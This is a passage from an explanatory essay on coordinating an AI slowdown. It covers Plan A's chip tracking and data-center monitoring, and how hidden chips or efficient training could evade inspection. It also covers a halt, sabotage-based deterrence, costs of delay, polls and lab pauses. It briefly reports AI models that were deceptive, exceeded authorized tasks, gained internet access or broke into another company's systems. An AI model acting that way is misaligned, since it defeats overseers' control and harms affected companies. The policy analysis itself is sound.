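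Verification makes cheating less likely, which raises *p*. It also limits the damage from misplaced trust, because a country that catches a cheat early can resume its own program. If early detection raised the value of going slow against a rushing rival from 0.2 to 0.4, the confidence needed would fall from 63% to about 36%. Inspectors who would catch most but not all cheating could therefore make a deal worthwhile between governments that trust each other very little.

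### Verification under Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the deal has to benefit each country even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat.

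The two governments would begin with new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, can produce them. The governments would order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and both would send inspectors to check that they comply.

Investigators would then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centers that use as much electricity as a power station produces, which makes them hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through chip companies' customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.

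Next, the governments would move these chips into licensed data centers that auditors from the other country could enter. New chips would go straight from the factory to the same sites. The auditors would install monitoring equipment and check that nobody had tampered with it. Alexander expects engineers would need another year or two to get the equipment ready. Rodriguez and Cox estimate the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data center.

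The equipment has to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. During training, chips in different racks exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a model answering users' questions mostly receives and sends text. Plan A would therefore remove the fast connections between racks and limit the speed of the remaining ones. At 10 megabytes a second, one full update to a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would take more than a day to leave a rack. Engineers could respond with training methods that need fewer exchanges, and nobody has shown how well such methods work at the largest scale.

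Auditors could also record the data going in and out of the chips, choose a small random sample and recompute the outputs with an approved model. If the results did not match, the chips would have been doing something else. It is hard to decide who should own the machine that does the recomputing. It could leak the other side's secrets if the inspecting country owns it, but if the inspected country does, the inspectors cannot be sure what program it is running.

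### Why the hidden chips set a time limit

Plan A assumes that China, or the United States, hides the 1.5% of chips that investigators miss and uses them to build the most dangerous AI it can. At first these chips would provide far too little computing power to compete, but they become more useful every year because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less.

Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Suppose the leading developer stops, and a cheat has a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power. If each halving takes *h* months, the cheat reaches the leader's level after

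$$T = h\,\log_2\frac{1}{f}$$

With 1.5% of the computing power, the cheat needs about six halvings. That takes four years at the central estimate, two and a half years at the fast end and seven at the slow end.

The AI Futures Project estimates more than a decade, partly because it is estimating the time to a harder milestone, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI improves itself quickly enough to give the cheat a decisive advantage. It also expects progress in algorithms to slow, because under Plan A most improvement would come from adding chips to monitored data centers, governments would hold back new training methods, and a secret program would have few chips for experiments. Those are good reasons to expect longer than four years. But AI systems were already speeding up AI research in 2026, and a secret program could use its own AI the same way. A decade is closer to what would happen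 if the deal worked well than to a safe minimum.

There is also evidence that chips are easy to lose track of. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would make up roughly a third of China's computing power, and these chips had evaded the kind of sales records that Plan A's investigators would rely on.

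This does not refute the 98.5% figure. Smugglers had to deceive American export officials, whereas a cheating government would also have to hide working data centers from inspectors inside its own borders. Chips smuggled by 2025 would also be a shrinking share of the total, falling to about a third of one percent of the 200 million or so H100 equivalents that Plan A assumes will exist worldwide by the start of 2029. The estimate would be hard to defend if smuggling grew as fast as the industry.

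Alexander gives two more reasons not to wait too long. Arms control agreements tend to break down eventually, and chips and algorithms will improve until a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model, when no inspector could find every project. Under Plan A, both countries would therefore continue developing AI under supervision. They would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities in the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s at AI that matches top human experts. They would keep those systems in guarded data centers and use them for alignment research.

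### A full halt, or the threat of sabotage

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft agreement with a simpler aim. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress toward superintelligence until somebody could develop it safely. Like Plan A, the agreement depends on tracking chips, but it has no schedule for raising the ceiling. MIRI accepts that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and surrender America's technological lead.

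A halt avoids one of the hardest problems in a supervised advance, because nobody has to check whether the next step is safe. In a supervised advance, some international body would have to examine the evidence of safety before a country could take its next step, and that would probably mean seeing the project's most valuable secrets. Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything a Chinese inspector saw would reach Beijing, where it could speed up a secret program.

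Plan A solves the same problem by eliminating most secrets. Companies would keep customers' conversations private but would have to publish how they train their models. This would make it easier for outsiders to check safety and would let everyone else catch up. China has reason to like the plan because it is behind. Carlsmith thinks the leading country's security agencies would find the plan very hard to accept.

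The weakness of a halt is that it might have to last a long time. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every eight months, it would fall by a factor of about a billion in twenty years. No method of counting chips could enforce a halt after a drop that large, so a long halt also requires governments to suppress research. MIRI's draft would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs.

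Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed a different way to restrain rivals in 2025. As Carlsmith describes it, they hope each country will hold back because it expects the others to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. The threat makes rushing less valuable. If it reduced that value below 0.2 in the example, a country would do better to go slow even if it expected its rival to rush.

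Unlike a treaty based on a shared fear of extinction, deterrence could also work on a leader who thinks AI is perfectly safe, since she only has to believe that the sabotage would succeed. Carlsmith sees another advantage in that such threats could arise from existing rivalries without negotiation. But his first impression is that the arrangement would be dangerously unstable, since it would fail once a country learned to protect its data centers. A government that thought it was close to doing so would have reason to hurry, and its rivals would have reason to attack before it succeeded.

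Treaties and threats can be combined. Carlsmith suggests that countries might deliberately build approved data centers where the other side could destroy them if the agreement failed.

### Objections to an international deal

A deal between the United States and China would leave out every other country. Alexander replies that no other country could do much with AI when these two jointly control the supply of chips, and Plan A would offer the rest access to AI, data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth. This argument is convincing while dangerous models need enormous data centers, but less so as the requirements fall. Carlsmith doubts that some countries, such as North Korea, would join voluntarily, and a coalition that attacked data centers to enforce its rules would risk starting a war.

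Algorithms are harder to control than chips, because researchers can discover and share them without conspicuous equipment. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that limits on data centers would not prevent extinction if somebody published a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. He wanted criminal penalties for spreading such research, and he wanted China and the United States to station officials permanently in each other's labs.

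Kokotajlo's team answered that Plan A already includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another reader estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, so limits on chips would slow that progress too. If so, the worst case, a breakthrough by a small group without many chips, is less likely but still possible.

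A further reply exposed a problem with the critic's own plan. If officials from both countries sat in every lab, both governments would learn of an extremely efficient AI method as soon as anyone discovered it. Each could then secretly use it on a small number of chips. Inspectors would be no help, and the deal would last only if each government was convinced enough of the danger to refuse to run the system even while suspecting that the other might. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. But he considers the difficulty of controlling algorithms a serious and perhaps fatal barrier to pauses lasting decades.

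Verification strict enough to make governments nearly certain that no secret research was happening would require surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary". His main worry about slowing AI is that it might concentrate power in one project, country or international body. Racing can also concentrate power, in whichever company or government wins. Plan A has no global regulator; each government would regulate its own companies and could see what the others were doing. So the worry about concentrated power applies most to a slowdown that one dominant country imposes on others, and much less to one in which each side inspects the other.

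Finally, the deal could collapse. By then the world would have more chips, and Kokotajlo warns that a renewed race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the old one. If the deal fails, he therefore wants the parties to destroy the data centers built since the agreement, so that they return roughly to where they began. They could not destroy published research, however, and dozens of labs might then be close to superintelligence instead of a few. Whether the world would be worse off than without the deal would depend on how much alignment research had achieved by then.

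### Companies under one government

Coordinating companies is harder in one way, because there are more of them. If any one lab can spoil a slowdown, each has to trust all the others. If a lab has four rivals, each 90% likely to hold back independently of the rest, the chance that all four do so is about 66%, barely above the 63% threshold in the earlier example. With five rivals, the chance falls below the threshold, to 59%.

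Companies in the same country also have a government with authority over all of them, which countries lack. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about domestic regulation than about treaties. In the arrangement he describes, a company would have to convince an independent agency that its next model was safe before developing it. The agency would keep the company's secrets from its competitors, and the companies would go on competing. Aviation regulators work in much the same way, certifying aircraft but not building them.

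A private agreement to slow down could also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products would invite that accusation. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe construction. A law that required every lab to slow down would avoid the problem, because the labs would not need to agree among themselves.

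Voluntary agreements have so far produced more statements than restraint. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on September 12. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, the labs signed an accord at the White House on September 29 promising to police themselves. By the end of November there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

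Amodei then argued that only legislation could ensure that every company complied. His suggestions included independent audits, evaluators working inside the labs, government power to block training or release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Because the wait would apply to every lab, none would fall behind its rivals by observing it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would benefit from rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. He has a point about audits and risk assessments, which cost small and large firms about the same. Lawmakers could exempt small models, but safety advocates also worry about those, especially ones that users can download and strip of safeguards. Sacks's objection is about who would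 bear the cost of regulation and does not include another way for the biggest labs to slow down together.

Amodei also hopes that labs can improve one another's behavior without any agreement, through what he calls a race to the top. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies often become more interested in the practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks this works to some extent, but he objects that Anthropic also has to race toward superintelligence to stay influential, which encourages its rivals to do the same. Competition for staff can spread practices that are easy to adopt, but a lab that stops training falls behind even if job applicants admire it.

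In December 2026, two rival labs acted together on a smaller problem. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they announced this in a joint statement on December 5. Both had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, and both were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also promised to move their own systems to newer cryptographic standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

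The conditions for coordination were unusually favorable. Only two companies were involved, neither needed the other's secrets, and both consulted the same government about what to disclose and when. Keeping quiet about the methods also required each company to give up much less than pausing a new model would.

Anthropic and OpenAI seem not to have taken the harder step of suspending their cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to do so, and notes that they appeared to be continuing. In their statement, the companies endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anyone who expects others to rush would reason the same way, but the argument is more persuasive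 for cryptography than for superintelligence, because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace the vulnerable system.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American law could not bind Chinese companies, so a lasting slowdown would need the two governments to cooperate. They began taking formal steps in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round planned for November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

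In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The incident channel would let each government warn the other promptly, which could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Regular contact might also make a larger agreement easier to negotiate. But a government can report its accidents without revealing where its chips are or what it is training.

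On November 19 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's account, in which Xi also said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments also have not defined a major military action or said how much human involvement would be enough.

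None of the announced terms limits how quickly either country develops AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also thought China was probably many years behind in chips. A government that believes this has little reason to accept a deal that would let its rival catch up, and its rival has little reason to expect it to slow down.

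Kokotajlo thinks carrying out Plan A would take hundreds of officials from each government in constant contact, working out the details together much as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they were allies against Germany. So far, the two governments that would carry out the plan have created a forum where this work could begin.

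## Accepting a costly slowdown

A government could understand the danger, have a treaty it trusts ready to sign, and still refuse because it would lose too much by slowing down. Political will is the readiness to accept those losses. People blame almost every kind of inaction on a lack of political will, so the term needs a clear definition before anyone can say whether governments and labs have it.

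### Defining political will

In *Defining Political Will*, Post, Raile and Raile (2010) describe political will as "the extent of committed support among key decision makers" for a particular solution to a particular problem. They break this into four parts. Enough decision makers must back the policy for it to pass and take effect. These decision makers must agree on what the problem is and that government must act on it. Their support must be genuine and strong. And they must have roughly the same solution in mind, one that could work.

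This is a good checklist for getting a law passed, but it treats a senator who doesn't recognize the problem because they have never seen the evidence about AI much like one who has seen the evidence but lacks the will to accept the lost revenue.

Post and colleagues also deliberately include state capacity, meaning the money, staff and authority to carry out a policy, because politicians often approve a program and then underfund it, as many governments do with their anticorruption agencies. If Congress created an AI regulator but refused to pay for engineers, that would be a sign of weak will. The regulator would lack capacity despite political will if Congress offered good salaries and the engineers still preferred to work at the labs.

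Public opinion is what people say they favor, and salience is how much they care about an issue compared with others. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast but chooses a candidate based on grocery prices gives that candidate little reason to act on AI. *Defining Public Will* (Raile, Raile and colleagues, 2014) warns against equating public will with majority opinion. Its definition also requires that people be resolved to address the problem and to keep acting together.

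Some writers would drop the phrase "political will" altogether. *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a paper on the British government's website, argues that failures to act often reflect collective action problems, in which nobody wants to move alone. That is a fair criticism of how people use the phrase. Asking whether a lab or government would accept a verified joint slowdown avoids the confusion, because nobody would have to move alone, but so far none has faced such an offer.

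In the meantime, observers have to rely on indirect signs. Post and colleagues suggest looking at where decision makers put money and staff, whether they will punish violations, and whether they make public promises that would be embarrassing to break. Knowing whom they answer to also helps. A speech in favor of caution is weaker evidence than a canceled product, because giving a speech requires little sacrifice.

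### Whose will counts

Political scientists use the term "veto players" for people whose agreement, or at least indifference, is needed to change a policy. A new American law on AI would ordinarily need a majority in the House, 60 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. President Donald Trump's opinion therefore counts for more than that of most voters for now, and he opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage.

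A lab leader can slow down her own company without a law requiring it, and Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to do so. In "burning a lead", a company that is ahead uses some of its lead, which is perhaps a few months, to work on safety and stays level with its rivals. In "dropping out of the race", it slows down even though it will fall behind and could lose its place in the industry. Investors cannot usually order either one, but they can make both harder by refusing to fund a company that has stopped growing.

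The longer a slowdown lasts, the more people have to keep agreeing to it. One executive can delay a model by a month, but a slowdown from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive at least two more American presidential elections, and Chinese leaders would have to stay committed too.

Voters can change who holds office, but perhaps not in time. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In August 2026 he told Lawfare that his median date for AI taking over AI research was also around 2028. By his estimate, the process he wants to prevent would probably have begun by the time the election's winner took office in January 2029.

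### What delay costs people now alive

Some people who accept that AI might kill everyone still think a long delay would be a mistake. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that a safe superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient whose disease will otherwise be fatal. The paper considers only the interests of people now alive.

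In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. After a successful launch of superintelligence, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once beats never launching when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x < 97\%$$

The 97% is only the risk at which average life expectancy comes out equal, and it depends heavily on the very large gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added just 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

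Nobody has to choose between now and never, however, and waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer. Let *P* be the current chance that a launch would kill everyone, and *λ* the proportional rate at which safety work reduces it each year. Let *m*₀ be a person's annual chance of dying today and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch. Bostrom's assumptions imply that it pays to keep waiting as long as

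$$\lambda P > m_0(1-P) - m_1$$

The left side is the AI risk that another year of safety work removes. The right side is roughly the harm from waiting, since people who die in the meantime miss a launch that might have saved them.

A remaining life expectancy of forty years corresponds to an annual death risk of 2.5%. Suppose AI risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year's work is then worth about 2.1 percentage points and the wait loses 1.9, so a delay is only just worthwhile. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay as eight months, or a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%. If safety work halved the risk every year, the best delays would be 2.6 years from a starting risk of 20% and 3.9 years from 50%, because the risk would soon be too small to justify waiting longer.

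These dates change under other assumptions. If people cared 3% less about each successive year, the eight months would become 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, launching immediately would be best. In many of his cases, Bostrom favors moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

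### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith accepts that delay does harm, but he thinks Bostrom's figure of 2.5% is far too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. He says he has not fully worked out why the two figures differ.

Much of the difference probably comes from how Bostrom's model spreads out deaths. The model uses a constant risk of 2.5% a year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. Real people mostly die when they are old, so fewer of them will die in the next five years than the constant rate implies. For a short delay, the current death rate is the better guide.

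Carlsmith also objects to leaving out future generations. If humanity's long-term survival matters most, the risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilization first. He estimates this risk at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century.

Putting his figures into the same rule changes the answer dramatically. These are the best waiting times if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk every year:

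| Annual risk while waiting | AI risk starts at 20% | AI risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, Bostrom's death rate | 8 months | 9 years |
| 0.75%, the current death rate | 11 years | 20 years |
| 0.1%, existential risk apart from AI | 29 years | 38 years |

The longer times are overestimates. People now alive would age during the wait, so their death rate would rise, and safety research is unlikely to keep removing a tenth of the risk for decades. Carlsmith concludes only that a delay of at least a few years, and potentially quite a bit more, would probably be worth it.

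In his own, simpler calculation, waiting a year lowers a living person's chance of survival by at most about 0.85 percentage points, the sum of the 0.75% and the 0.1%, and lowers civilization's by about 0.1 points. Delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts AI risk by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on whose survival matters. If a year's work brought the risk from 20% down to 18%, waiting would be worthwhile on either view. If it brought the risk down only to 19.8%, waiting would still help civilization but would leave the average person alive today worse off.

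The same reasoning counts against very long pauses to remove small risks. If the danger from AI were only 1%, and a year of research removed a tenth of it, the gain of 0.1 percentage points would barely make up for the delay, even for civilization. Carlsmith criticizes advocates of restraint who ignore this. He also worries that AI will make biological weapons easier to build during a slowdown, which would make waiting more dangerous. But waiting would do less harm if doctors could use less dangerous AI to save lives in the meantime.

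Bostrom acknowledges that his paper leaves out important factors, so it is not a complete case for speed. Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads it as arguing mostly for rushing. He calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances, even though he is 58 and, on Bostrom's account, older people stand to lose most from a delay. Carlsmith argues that if these models captured what people want, people would be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and most plainly aren't.

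The dispute matters for judging political will because someone can refuse a slowdown for reasons other than greed or cowardice. A leader who put the danger at 20%, expected safety research to go slowly, and cared only about people now alive could turn down a perfectly enforceable treaty on principle. Carlsmith replies that if such opponents grant that in some realistic cases humanity survives only by slowing down, their position in those cases is that "our plan is to die".

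### Money and the fear of losing

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. For comparison, Carlsmith cites an estimate that the Allies spent about $6 trillion in today's money to win the Second World War.

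A slowdown would put only part of that at risk, because companies could go on selling access to existing models and many of the data centers would still be in use. In an extreme case, where the whole $3 trillion had been spent and began to earn money a year late, the delay would cost $240 billion at a hypothetical financing cost of 8%. Alphabet and Meta were already spending more cash than they took in because of the building boom, which leaves them less able to wait for returns.

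Carlsmith thinks that restraint could let authoritarian countries catch up with democracies or overtake them, and that people concerned about AI safety have often been too quick to dismiss this risk. In the worst case, one of those countries might use AI to make its power permanent. A poorly designed slowdown could also provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. A government official who gives these dangers a lot of weight may refuse a slowdown even if she has no financial interest in AI.

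### What Americans say they want

In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, published on October 8, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was too fast.

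In 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a survey in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February. The questions differed, so the small changes mean little. Clear pluralities or majorities have favored slower AI for three years, but no law has slowed it, so public opinion alone has not been enough.

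Public support for an AI slowdown depends on what it would involve. In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* adds that the question specified "even if" the standards slowed development. The Quinnipiac poll also found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Politico's pollsters asked about a pause the same month, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted one, 31% wanted development to continue, and 22% did not know. Support was higher on the left (58%) than on the right (44%).

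CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and that most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The United States could do both if China slowed down even more, but slowing down alone would make it harder to outpace China.

In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Because voters had to choose between the two, this is stronger evidence that they would accept a costly slowdown than a question about speed alone would provide. But "careful" sounds attractive, respondents lost nothing by choosing it, and the pollsters did not ask how large a lead they would give up.

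One poll did include a price, though for building AI infrastructure rather than slowing it down. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of people supported a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% at $50. If $5 a month can reduce support that much, it would be unwise to assume that support for a slowdown would survive a fall in people's retirement savings. Post and colleagues cite the economist Anthony Downs, who observed that the public often loses interest in a problem once it realizes what solving it would require.

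*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but slightly less than half said it about competing with China. This ranking suggests that a president could defend a slowdown to voters, even one that gave up some of America's lead. But it covers only goals within AI policy, so it doesn't show whether anyone would change their vote over AI when prices or health care were also at stake.

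### What the labs have given up

OpenAI has accepted some delays. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it also said that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

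OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

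OpenAI paused twice and shelved a model without a binding agreement that its rivals would stop too, so competition does not rule out every unilateral pause. In Carlsmith's terms, it burned a little of its lead. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, the first covered only part of the company's training, and a successor to the shelved model came out in November. OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, and business customers do not want a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions, so a company with no interest in catastrophic risk might also have held the model back.

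In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

Critics saw this as evidence that Anthropic would not keep a promise once doing so required a sacrifice. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also pointed to the February decision. By November 24 they counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

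Anthropic's argument is reasonable as far as coordination goes, and the company later said it expected to join a pause if other leading developers verifiably did. But the old promise was useful even if a lone pause would have achieved little, because it committed Anthropic to a sacrifice that did not depend on anyone else. Outsiders could have watched whether the company made it. They now have to rely on what Anthropic says it would do in a joint pause that nobody has arranged. Amodei has said the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but the company would make that judgment itself.

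### Bills and lobbying

Proposals in Congress have not led to a slowdown. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race. Lawmakers in both parties had proposed other measures by early October, but Pointer reported that none was likely to advance soon, with Congress in recess before the midterm elections.

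Voters have not given either party much of a mandate on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. That could tempt his opponents to take up the issue, but it could also mean that people don't yet connect their worries about AI with their choice of candidate.

*More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported in March that the investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other AI billionaires had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterms to elect candidates friendly to AI and lobby for light regulation. Six months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the industry leaders who said it was time to pace AI development. Brockman's spending came before Altman's statement and does not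 necessarily reflect company policy, but legislators have reason to ask which position OpenAI's leaders would spend money to defend.

The spending is small next to what the industry has at stake. In the same article, Birnbaum put four technology companies' planned 2026 investment in AI infrastructure at $650 billion. A $100 million lobbying campaign would be less than a six-thousandth of that, so companies that expected a serious slowdown bill to pass could easily afford to spend much more to fight it.

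Local resistance may be more effective at slowing AI than concern about extinction. Birnbaum cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 65% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. People with these complaints can pressure local officials without first convincing them that AI might escape human control. But a town that blocks a data center may only send it to another town, and a company that offers cheap electricity could win over many of these opponents, ending their support for slower AI without reducing the danger.

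### The odds of Plan A

Kokotajlo does not expect governments to adopt Plan A, the plan he recommends. His team puts the chance of something like it at 5 to 20%. On the Lawfare podcast in August, the host noted that Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He had also lowered the chance of Plan D, in which the United States races ahead without slowing down, from 30% to 20%.

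Of the ten points of probability that Plan D lost, seven went to outcomes other than Plan A. These include a slowdown of a few months that keeps America ahead of China, a longer slowdown in which America also tries to hold China back by force or sabotage, and a complete shutdown of AI development. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that Kokotajlo's confidence that governments would do something rose more than his confidence that they would accept the deal in Plan A.

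An 18% chance of Plan A reflects more than the chance that leaders have enough political will. They might be willing to accept a slowdown but fail to agree on inspections, or they might never believe the danger is real. Kokotajlo sees more demand for domestic rules, which Americans want whatever China does, and he now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the United States and China reach a deal. He still published it, and in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he said it was good to recommend the right policy even to an audience that probably would not listen.

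Carlsmith calls widespread political will the "first and most central bottleneck" to serious restraint, but he warns against judging it only by today's politics. He thinks people may become willing to make sacrifices that now seem out of the question as AI changes more of their lives and evidence of its dangers accumulates.

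## Past dangers in which one part was present and another missing

If recognition, coordination and political will are separate, there should be past dangers in which one was present and another was missing. If all three were always present or missing together, it would be simpler to say that some societies handle danger well and others badly.

Three dangers of the twentieth century make a reasonable test, because each required governments to give up something useful. Governments solved the problem of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, failed to agree on controlling atomic weapons in 1946, and signed a ban on biological weapons that the Soviet Union broke on a huge scale. Three cases can show that competence, coordination or political will is sometimes present while another of them is missing, but are too few to show how often this happens. Historians also have to guess what leaders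 would have done with better information or more trustworthy rivals.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight breaks them apart there, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. According to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012), the expected harms included more skin cancer, damage to crops and possibly drastic changes in climate.

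DuPont, the largest producer, advertised in 1975 that it would stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed they caused a health hazard. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, contrasts this promise with the chairman's remark, published in a trade magazine about two weeks later, that the theory was "a science fiction tale". In 1979 DuPont was still saying nobody had detected any ozone depletion. This claim was hard to refute while the warning rested on laboratory chemistry and projections.

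In 1978, without waiting for proof or a treaty, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, where manufacturers had cheap replacements. There was little public pressure in these years. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, cites the UN's official history of the ozone issue, which found very few news stories about it between 1977 and 1985. The New York Times ran about 20 in 1982, but in each of the other years ten leading newspapers together ran fewer than that.

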